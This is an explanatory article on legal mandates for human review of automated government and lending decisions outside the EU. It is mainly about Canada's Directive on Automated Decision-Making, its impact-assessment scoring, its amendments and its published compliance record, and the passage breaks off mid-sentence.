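# Human review mandates for automated decisions outside the European Union

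## What a human review mandate requires, and the law before 2019

A human review mandate is a binding rule that requires a person to decide a case, or be available to review the decision, when software makes or influences the outcome. Governments apply such rules to decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a visa, a welfare payment or a job interview. The European Union's version is the best known, but Canada, China, South Korea, the United Kingdom, parts of the United States and several other jurisdictions now have their own. These rules differ considerably in what they require organisations to do.

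Suppose someone applies online for a car loan. The bank's software calculates a score from the applicant's income, debts and payment history, and refuses the loan within a minute because the score is just below the cut-off. The bank's obligations to the applicant depend on the form of the local mandate.

### Four forms of mandate

Under a rule of *human final decision*, a loan officer would have had to make the decision before the bank could send the refusal, using the score only as advice. Canada's 2019 directive requires this of federal departments for decisions at the upper end of its four impact levels. Some agencies do something similar by automating only approvals. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes how the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration lets software approve family immigration and citizenship applications, while a caseworker handles every application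 the software does not approve.

*Review on request* lets the refusal stand until the applicant objects. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has issued non-binding guidance on this for lenders. Its *Recommandation concernant l'évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026) advises them to tell people, as soon as their application arrives, that they can ask for a fresh examination after a refusal. Applicants must then be able to comment on their own finances, perhaps in an interview, which a lender without branches can hold remotely. The review happens only if the applicant knows about it and asks.

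A *right to refuse* lets the applicant keep a fully automated decision from applying to them. This protection can be weak. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, pointed out that a legislature could satisfy the European right of 1995 just by letting people object, so machine decisions would still apply to everyone who stayed silent. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to look critically at the criteria behind the decision, not to change them.

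A *general duty of oversight* applies to the system rather than to individual cases. The bank must have people who monitor its scoring software and can intervene, but nobody has to review the refused applicant's file. The applicant may benefit from this duty without being able to invoke it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes such a duty, which Palmiotto explains as requiring the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it.

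### What brings a decision under the rule

A mandate also needs a trigger, the condition that brings a decision under it. If the trigger is *full automation*, the duties apply only when no person took part in the decision in a way the law recognizes. A *material influence* trigger applies the duties whenever the software's output substantially influenced the result, even if a person signed the decision.

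The difference matters because organisations can try to avoid a law that covers only fully automated decisions by adding a person to the process. Suppose a bank pays one clerk to click "confirm" on each loan rejection that its software proposes, several hundred a day. The bank can then argue that a person decides its loans, and the applicant loses the review, the right to refuse and any explanation that came with them. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) calls this arrangement "quasi-automation" and observes that the rules for automated decisions cease to apply once a person rubber-stamps the output.

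Governments have used the argument too. Between 2015 and 2020 the British Home Office ran a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The risk level determined how closely officials looked at each applicant. Palmiotto reports that when two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on that defence.

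Lawyers have tried to close the gap by reading "solely automated" loosely. Bygrave argued in 2000 that "solely" had to cover a decision that a person formally makes without actively assessing the machine's result, since otherwise the rule would have almost no effect. European regulators later took much the same view. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that when a bank's decision depends decisively on the agency's score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Palmiotto welcomes the ruling but doubts that it will apply easily to other cases. The evidence in SCHUFA showed that the bank had little discretion left, and few cases will be so clear. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the data protection supervisor of the EU's institutions, recommends that organisations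 presume a decision is automated wherever their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

If a law covers decisions that software materially influences, and not only fully automated ones, a company has no reason to hire a clerk just to approve the software's output. But a lot of ordinary software influences decisions, so lawmakers have to say how much influence is enough. The broader test may also weaken a useful incentive. When a law covers only fully automated decisions, and regulators check whether human reviewers have real power, a bank has a reason to give its loan officers that power because doing so takes its decisions outside the law.

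### What counts as adequate review

If the clerk who clicks "confirm" does not count as a reviewer, the law needs a test for who does. Later laws use different combinations of four criteria: the reviewer's training, access to information beyond the system's output, authority to change the result, and time to do the review. Some laws state these criteria explicitly, while others rely on a general standard, such as the United Kingdom's "meaningful human involvement".

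The CNIL's questions for lenders are unusually concrete. On training, it asks whether the loan officer understands how the tool works and where it fails, knows that people tend both to over-accept and to over-reject a machine's advice, and could do the analysis without the tool. The officer should have timely access to all the relevant data, including at least what the tool used, and enough time to examine the file. On authority, the CNIL asks whether superiors, the procedure, a badly designed interface or fear of the consequences might deter the officer from departing from the score. It also suggests that lenders count how often final decisions depart from the score. This count is easy to collect but hard to interpret alone, because an officer who never disagrees with the tool may not be paying attention or may simply have a good tool.

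Each of these elements has failed somewhere. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and employment advisers had the power to change the category. The EDPS recounts that heavy workloads, little training and missing guidelines kept advisers from using that power, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Wagner cites an average of 12 seconds for EU border guards to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. They are unlikely to have much longer to weigh an algorithm's suggestion.

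Explaining a system's output to reviewers can make their decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and included a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians' accuracy dropped significantly. This is a good reason to give reviewers information beyond the output, such as the applicant's own documents, rather than just a clearer explanation of the score.

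A reviewer could have all four and still let bad decisions through. In a study by the European Commission's research centre, also cited in the EDPS paper, 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that feature, and some received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments between 2016 and 2019, had the same weakness on a national scale. Staff could in theory stop a wrong debt notice, but management set targets for volume. The EDPS accordingly lists "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight, which is sensible but hard to write into a statute.

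Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made the broadest survey of such rules. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, among them provisions from Brazil, Kenya, Quebec and South Africa, and sorted them into three categories:

| What the policy does | Number of policies |
|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 |
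| Stresses that the human decision-maker keeps discretion | 14 |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 |

Nearly half of the rules relied on the trigger that a nominal reviewer can defeat, and only about one in six required human involvement of any particular quality. Green's main criticism applies to all of them. The evidence suggests that people often fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes, so the rules can make flawed systems seem legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Overseers miss mistakes partly because they have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, Green told the *Financial Times* (Ford School, 2025). Green proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the form of oversight with evidence, then win public approval before using either.

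*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

### France, the European Union and the United States before 2019

The idea of requiring human review predates the current wave of AI by decades. France's parliament completed its data protection law in December 1977, though the law is known by its January 1978 date. Article 2 of the final text, in Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any judgment of human behaviour on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions, it barred such processing only as the sole basis, so a bank could use a profile if it also relied on something else. This wording already raised the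 problem of the nominal reviewer. Article 3 gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

A 2001 case tested the law on credit scoring. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled a CNIL recommendation against using nationality in loan scores. According to an account in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the court found no discrimination partly because nationality was one factor in a calculation that did not lead to a refusal by itself, without a person examining the individual application.

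By Bygrave's count, fewer than a handful of countries had comparable provisions before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the directive gave every person a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects "based solely on automated processing" that evaluated personal traits such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had worried that people would lose any influence over decisions based on their "data shadow". It had also worried that officials would defer to a computer's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Because a human took part in such decisions, Article 15 covered them only if a court read "solely" broadly.

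Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European regulators read it as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must provide human intervention on request and let the person state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. In 2000, Bygrave thought it unclear how far countries outside Europe would follow Article 22's predecessor.

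American law instead started from the seriousness of the loss. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state could not cut off a person's welfare payments without first holding a hearing. The recipient could speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official had to give reasons. This applied whether a caseworker or a computer had proposed the cut. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits were cut off. It told judges to weigh what the person stood to lose, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the burden on the government.

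Private lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit but did not have to offer a hearing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 contained an early form of the material influence trigger, requiring a lender to notify an applicant when it refused credit wholly or partly because of a credit report. Amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 entitled the applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal. The car loan applicant could therefore learn that the bank thought their debts were too high, but had no general federal right to have a person reconsider the decision.

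### A scale for judging enforcement

A mandate can be strictly worded and still affect no one. Five steps help to distinguish a mandate's text from its enforcement, and the French law of 1978 provided for each of them, at least in outline.

| Step | What it means | Provision in the French law of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on paper | A binding text sets the requirement | Article 2 limits automated decisions |
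| Self-report | The organisation gives its own account of compliance | Private bodies file a declaration with the CNIL before processing begins |
| Outside inspection | Someone independent examines the system or its files | The CNIL can check on site and demand documents |
| Sanction | An authority penalises a breach | The CNIL can issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors |
| Remedy | The affected person gets a new decision, a correction or compensation | People can contest the reasoning and have wrong data corrected |

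A rule has not reached the third step if the regulator has a power of inspection but has never used it. Which breach a penalty covers also matters. Article 41 of the French law set a penalty of six months to three years in prison, a fine of 2,000 to 200,000 francs, or both, for processing personal data without completing the required formalities. A bank that completed the formalities and then made its decisions by score alone committed no offence under that article.

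The steps also do not always come in order. A regulator can fine the bank and still leave the applicant without a car loan. In *Goldberg*, the welfare recipients won the right to a hearing by going to court, with no regulator involved.

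## Canada's directive of 2019 and its four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a set of orders from the federal government to its own departments. Jane Philpott, then president of the Treasury Board, launched it on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Treasury Board is the committee of ministers that manages the government's money and staff, and the Secretariat is the department that serves it. Departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.

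Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Canada Trends and Developments*, count the directive among the first binding rules on governments' use of automated decisions. They note that a general AI law has been harder to pass; the government's bill lapsed before the 2025 federal election. The directive does not cover private companies, so it does not protect the car loan applicant. It matters to people who apply to the federal government for a benefit, permit, visa or job.

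### Which bodies and decisions the directive covers

About 97 federal institutions must comply with the directive, according to the June 2025 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency does not have to, because its founding statute takes it outside the directive. This is a big gap, since the agency assesses most Canadians' taxes and pays family benefits. The Canadian Armed Forces are also outside the directive because they do not meet the statutory definition of a department, although the Department of National Defence does. National security systems are exempt too, but the Secretariat wants departments to meet every requirement that would not harm security.

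The directive applies to *administrative decisions*, which officials make under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative and which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The guide's examples include assessing a benefit application, deciding whether someone may enter Canada, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. The person affected need not be Canadian or live in Canada.

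The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive therefore applies even when an officer makes the final decision, because part of that decision is automated if a program supplies judgment the officer would otherwise have exercised. The program might give the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the applicant's file. Sorting applications by complexity also counts if a machine worked out the criteria. The British Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that it only allocated applications, but that defence would probably have failed under the Canadian rule.

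This trigger is broader than a test of material influence, because nobody has to show that the output swayed the officer. A department cannot avoid the directive by adding a clerk who clicks "confirm". Many modest tools therefore fall within scope, but the directive requires little of systems at the lower impact levels.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applies the directive only to software that makes or informs a judgment. This excludes software that calculates a fee from a published formula, checks that an applicant has filled in every field, or rejects everyone under 18 because the regulations plainly set that age. The results can look odd, since the age check may refuse a person without any human involvement and escape the directive, while a summary that an officer barely glances at is covered. The distinction makes sense if the legislature has settled the question, but it doesn't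 protect applicants when a programmer gets a simple rule wrong.

The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers older systems only once a department significantly modifies them, for example by using them on a new group of people. Security patches and routine maintenance do not count as significant modifications. The directive also applies to pilots whose output affects real applicants, but not to tests on sample data.

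### What each level requires

Every system within scope gets an impact level from I to IV. The main differences between the levels, in the directive's 2023 version, are these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none; brief and reversible | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high; irreversible |
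| Who may decide | Software alone | Software alone | A person must take the final decision | A person must take the final decision |
| Expert peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

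The deputy head is the civil servant who runs the department. At Levels III and IV, departments must also explain each refusal to the person concerned. Some duties, such as testing for bias and taking legal advice, apply at every level.

At Levels I and II, the software can refuse someone without an officer's involvement. At Levels III and IV, the directive requires a human to make the final decision and "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process. So having an officer review the case only at the end, after the system has assembled and weighed everything, would not satisfy the directive.

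The 2023 wording meets some of the four criteria for adequate review (training, information, authority and time) better than others. It is strongest on training, because staff must learn enough to "review, explain and oversee" the system. Authority is implicit, since a person who makes the final decision can presumably depart from the system's recommendation. The directive does not require the officer to look at anything beyond the system's output, and it sets no minimum time per case, so an officer who reviews cases in name only could arguably still make the final decisions.

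### How the questionnaire sets the level

The level comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire that the department fills in about its own system. The version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (dated May 2026) has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce the risk. Answers to the risk questions add up to a *raw impact score* of at most 169 points.

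| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

The department then expresses its score as a percentage of 169. A result of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, 26% to 50% at Level II, 51% to 75% at Level III, and above 75% at Level IV.

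The directive's 2023 text describes the levels almost entirely by what the decision does to people, yet the questions on impact carry fewer points than the questions on data. A system could get the maximum for impact and for type of decision, 60 points together, and still reach only 36% if every other answer scored zero, which would put it in Level II, where software may decide alone. No real system is likely to score zero everywhere else, since it will usually hold personal information and serve people in some difficulty. But even with the maximum in both areas, a system needs another 27 points from the others before the directive requires a human to make the final decision.

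The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions, where an unknown risk counts as a small one.

Departments complete the AIA at least twice, first at the start of the design phase to learn what the directive will require of them, and again shortly before launch to check that their answers match the system they built. They publish the second version, and must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

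From Level II upwards, an expert then checks the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks reviewers to compare the AIA with the available documents and confirm the impact level before they look at anything else. If they find a discrepancy that requires a new AIA, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The review is a real check on false or careless answers, but the department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the work, and can publish a summary instead of the full report. Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the review that might have caught the mistake.

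### How mitigation can remove the human final decision

The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. They cover consultations, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a process for challenging decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of the points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its raw impact score, and one that earns fewer deducts nothing.

Suppose a department is designing software to assess applications for a disability benefit. Its first AIA gives a raw impact score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts the system at Level III. The mitigation answers earn 55 of 77 points, or 71%, which is too low for a deduction, so an officer will have to make every final decision.

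During development the team adds an audit trail, more checks on its data and a fuller privacy assessment. In the second AIA the mitigation score rises to 63 points, or 82%. The risks have not changed, so the raw score is still 90, but the department may now deduct 15% of it:

90 − (0.15 × 90) = 76.5, and 76.5 / 169 = 45%.

The system is now at Level II, so the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision, the deputy head to approve the system, or anyone to take the training courses.

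Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instructions, carrying out the safeguards that a level requires does not change the level, which can change only through a new AIA. Those safeguards can still lead to a lower level, because the department must complete a new AIA before launch anyway, and the scoring rules give credit for measures in place by then. The rule only prevents a department from treating its system as Level II without redoing the assessment.

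If the department acted on this result by letting the software decide disability claims without an officer, it would change how the system works. It would then have to answer the risk questions for the new design, and some answers might score higher. The deduction moves any raw score from 87 to 99 points from Level III to Level II, so the system in this example could gain another nine points and stay at Level II. The rules therefore allow a department to remove the human final decision from systems in the lower part of Level III if they qualify for the deduction.

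The deduction reasonably rewards departments for building safeguards early, since a system with clean data and a good audit trail is probably less dangerous than one without. But a department can earn it without having a competent person look at individual cases, because none of the mitigation categories assesses that. A department could score nothing on consultations, which are worth 10 points, and still qualify on the other 67. It also earns credit for steps the directive requires at every level, such as checking data quality. An audit trail will show only how the software went wrong, and an applicant whose medical history does not fit the form needs an officer to read it.

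The deduction also lowers a Level IV system with a raw score between 129 and 149 to Level III. A human must still make the final decision, but a second expert reviewer is no longer required, and the deputy head can approve the system without going to the Treasury Board.

### The amendments of 2023

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times. The first review led to a revised text in 2021, and the second produced guidance on interpreting it. The third brought larger changes, which took effect on 25 April 2023. By then the timing of publication had become a concern, and its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists both peer review and the release of AIAs among the challenges.

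Catherine Luelo, then the government's chief information officer, set out seven changes in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The amendments extended the directive to decisions about the government's own employees, including hiring, performance management and security screening. They required departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launching a system. They also strengthened the rules on bias testing and explanations, added questions about disability to the AIA, and lengthened the interval between reviews of the directive to two years. New systems had six months to comply and existing ones had a year.

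The amendments gave outsiders more to read before a system began operating, but none of the seven changes affected what the officer has to do at Levels III and IV, where a human still makes the final decision.

### The 2024 draft and the text of June 2025

The fourth review addressed the quality of human involvement. In November 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set draft wording beside the existing text. At Levels III and IV, the draft kept the requirement that a human make the final decision and added that people review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them. An officer who approved every recommendation unread would clearly break this rule. The draft still set no minimum time for the review and did not say which documents the officer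 should see.

For Levels I and II, the draft proposed something closer to a general duty of oversight. Software could still make decisions alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override those decisions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), this was meant to clarify that people remain involved even when the system makes the decision. The draft would not have given applicants a right to request an override.

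Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to correct problems. The override records would give the Secretariat something like the count that the CNIL recommends to French lenders.

The consultation also suggested a separate directive listing uses that the government should avoid altogether. Examples included police action against a person based only on a predicted probability of crime, and inferring emotions to make a decision without human oversight. Adding a nominal human reviewer would be enough to exempt either use.

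The Treasury Board's amended directive followed in June 2025. That summer, *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from the advertising trade body IAB Canada, reported the Secretariat's update and mentioned monitoring for human rights implications. The draft had proposed such monitoring, which the 2023 text had not spelled out.

Other proposals have clearly taken effect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2026 instructions for the AIA require departments to approve the assessment as well as review and update it, and to publish it on the government's open data portal. They refer to two reporting requirements, where the 2023 text had one. In the draft, the second required a senior official to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The questionnaire now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34.

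The directive probably also now covers agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, which it excluded until 2025. The draft proposed to end that exclusion. The Government of Canada's scope guide mentions the exclusion in its June 2024 edition but not in its June 2025 edition.

The evidence on human review is thinner. The 2026 instructions confirm that human involvement still increases with the impact level, but they do not repeat the phrase about accuracy and appropriateness, or the power to override. The directive's renumbering is weak evidence that the duty to record overrides was adopted. The clause on peer review moved from 6.3.5 in the 2023 text to 6.3.7, so clauses were added before it, and the draft placed the duty to record overrides in that part. But the draft numbered peer review 6.3.6, so the final text differs from the draft there in some way.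 The requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV is well established, while the stronger standard for the officer's review is so far only a documented proposal.

Existing systems got more time to meet the amended directive. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a consultancy's Button Newsletter, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems that departments developed or bought before 24 June 2025. The date is plausible because the Secretariat's scope guide carries the date 24 June 2025, and the 2023 amendments also gave existing systems exactly one year. If the date is right, the transition is over, and systems from April 2020 onward must now meet the amended text too.

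### Sanctions, exceptions and complaints

Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, if a department fails to comply, the Treasury Board may take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and that it considers appropriate. A separate compliance framework outlines the consequences for institutions and individual officials. The directive sets no fines and ties no specific penalty to any breach, so a department that let software make Level III decisions alone could not tell from the directive what consequences it would face.

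The 2024 draft deleted even this section because, according to the Secretariat, it duplicated the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy that the directive falls under. If so, the deletion would leave the Treasury Board's powers intact, but an official who read only the directive would no longer see them mentioned.

Oversight stays inside the government, where the Secretariat's chief information office maintains the AIA, advises departments on how to complete it and oversees their compliance. The draft would have added a duty to monitor how departments apply the directive and to publish an annual summary of their reports. When a department licenses proprietary software, the directive requires it to make sure that the government keeps the right to access and test the software for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and the right to bring in outside auditors. A supplier's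 trade secrets should therefore not prevent an examination.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide, a department that cannot meet a requirement can ask for an exception. The department identifies the requirement and explains why it cannot comply. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the project and the department's chief information officer both approve the request, and the department then emails it to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board. The guide does not exclude the requirement that a human make the final decision from this procedure. It also gives no criteria for judging the department's reason and does not mention publishing the exceptions that the board grants.

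The applicant has no role in this process. Under the 2023 text, a department must tell people about any existing means of challenging the decision, such as an appeal under the law that created the benefit. The draft would have required those means to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Neither version creates a new appeal or gives a person refused by software at Level I or II the right to have an officer reconsider the case. Quebec has since written this kind of review on request into its own statute.

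The directive also doesn't let anyone complain that a department scored its AIA too low, or that the officer at Level III merely approved what the software proposed. The disability claimant in the example could appeal the refusal or ask the Federal Court to review it under ordinary administrative law. Either way, the claimant would be challenging the decision about the benefit, and would first have to find out how the department had used the software.

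## What Canada's published record shows, 2020 to 2026

The Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) that departments publish are the main public evidence of compliance with Canada's directive, and for years there were very few. In the directive's early days, the *Globe and Mail* found only one, from the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported two in 2021. About a year later, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Treasury Board Secretariat staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, counted five. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* reported 18 in early 2024, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22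 by that August.

Bitar and colleagues gave innocent reasons for the slow start. The directive covers only systems from April 2020 onward, and the pandemic then drew staff away to other work. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive. When journalists raised the low count, the Treasury Board replied that each institution is responsible for publishing its own assessments.

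Departments have added more assessments since August 2024. The Open Government Portal lists one from the border agency in November 2024, for a remote reporting program, and one from the federal police that December, for software that transcribes and translates. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), added in March, covers a tool for handling public servants' pay cases. These bring the total to at least 25, unless departments have withdrawn some.

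The best evidence on impact levels comes from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), which has published the most Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs). IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, lists seven AIAs published by September 2023. All seven put the system at Level II, so the directive did not require a human to make the final decision for any of them. Where an immigration officer does make the final decision, it is because of the department's own design or some other law.

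### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the federal government published its first register of AI systems across departments. Shafqat Ali, the President of the Treasury Board, called it "an important step in building public trust" (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Officials compiled it from existing documents, including algorithmic impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. The register is an early version for gathering feedback, according to a description hosted by the OECD.

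Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organisations. They first counted the systems by user, developer, status and data. One researcher then coded each entry's text for what it revealed about the algorithm, office procedures and human discretion, and all four authors settled doubtful cases together. They did not measure how often independent coders would have agreed. The researchers studied how the government describes its systems and did not test any of them.

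| Feature | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Intended for government employees | 86.3% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |
| Use personal information | 21.4% |
| Data practices not specified | 24.4% |

Comparing the 25 AIAs with all 409 systems in the register would exaggerate the gap. Many entries are chat assistants, translation tools or pilots that make no decision about anyone. The register also includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not bind. A fairer comparison might be with the 88 or so systems that use personal information, since a decision about an individual nearly always requires it. Some of those 88 will still fall outside the directive, and some entries that do not specify what data they use may fall within it. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the register, because it does not identify which systems need an AIA.

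Das and colleagues note that few entries have a completed AIA. They also cite an earlier tally by a research centre at Western University, which found that only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment. If the 303 include tools that the directive doesn't cover, that figure may also understate compliance.

The register's entries generally leave authority with trained staff but rarely explain how those staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. The border agency's Fuzzy Search is the most worrying example. It flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register, yet its entry has almost nothing on how officers review a flag. A reader can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it triggers mandatory screening, which is probably the most important fact about the system for a traveller.

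This information is missing partly because the form had fields for a system's purpose, users, status, capabilities, data, results and supplier, but none for human review. The border agency may well train its officers thoroughly but have had nowhere to record it. The study's criticism is still fair when applied to the register, because outsiders can't use it to check whether a department's human reviewers are more than nominal.

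The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises a second version of the AI register by the end of 2026 and reports "substantial progress" as of June 2026. The promised additions include how each model was trained and what measures are in place for accountability, quality and bias. Human review could fit under accountability, but the commitment does not mention it by name. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa recommended a standard list of information for each system, as in the United Kingdom, and a dashboard to track the number of entries and the categories of use over time.

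### How the visa triage works

The immigration department's system for visitor visas has the most detailed public record of any Canadian case. The system began in 2018 as a pilot on online applications from China, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). In January 2022 the department extended it to every visitor visa application from outside Canada. IRCC released the system's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) on 21 January, three days before announcing the extension, according to the Open Government Portal.

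Suppose someone in Manila who visited Canada six years ago applies to visit again. The model sorts applications by complexity, and IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives certain people approved in the past ten years as an example of non-complex cases. If this application counts as routine, the software approves the person's *eligibility*, which means meeting visitor visa conditions such as having enough money and being likely to leave on time. An officer then checks *admissibility*, which covers matters such as criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. The officer can reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it.

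If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer assesses the entire application. IRCC (2022) stated that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never recommends a refusal. In June 2023, the government told the House of Commons again that only an officer can refuse an application, according to openparliament.ca. Norway's immigration directorate divides the work similarly.

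Officers do not see the rules that sorted the file or any of the system's analysis. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found this in the AIA, which presents it as a way to protect officers' judgment from the algorithm. This is sensible, since officers cannot defer to a risk score they never see, but it also prevents them from questioning the software's reasons for approving someone's eligibility. They may then have little reason to look at eligibility again. The protection works better for applicants whom the software did not approve, because an officer examines their files from the start. Even then, officers might guess from the kind of files they receive that the system considers those files difficult.

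Not every immigration program keeps an officer in the process. Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes two in which software can issue the final approval:

| Program | What software can approve | What an officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas visitor visas | Eligibility in routine cases | Checks admissibility and makes the final decision |
| Residence for spouses and partners | Eligibility of routine sponsors and applicants | Checks admissibility and makes the final decision |
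| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part in routine cases | Assesses the refugee and makes the final decision |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | Some applications in full | Handles the applications that software does not approve |
| Electronic travel authorization | Some applications in full | Handles the applications that software does not approve |

The department has completed AIAs for the first four but not for the electronic travel authorization, because it built that system before the requirement existed. The exemption is significant because the system can admit people to the program without any officer looking at their applications.

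### What the assessment leaves out

The AIA for visitor visas rates the triage system's overall impact as moderate. It rates the effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only sorts files, approves some of them and follows immigration law. Das and colleagues point out that only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation. The department reports that it tests for bias, logs overrides and keeps an audit trail, but it has not published many of the documents outsiders would need to check this.

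The peer review does not fill the gap. Canada's National Research Council wrote it in 2018, more than three years before the department extended the system to all overseas applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that the review predates the directive and does not cover everything in it. The reviewers concentrated on the model, a decision tree that classifies applications through a series of simple tests, and largely did not examine how officers work with the results. They praised the model's transparency and suggested trying more complex methods, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

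To compare these documents with applicants' experience, the same study collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025. Software grouped the posts by theme into 42 clusters. Three clusters, with about 5% of the posts, dealt directly with visitor visas, and the researchers read these closely. They found three mismatches between the official account and what applicants described:

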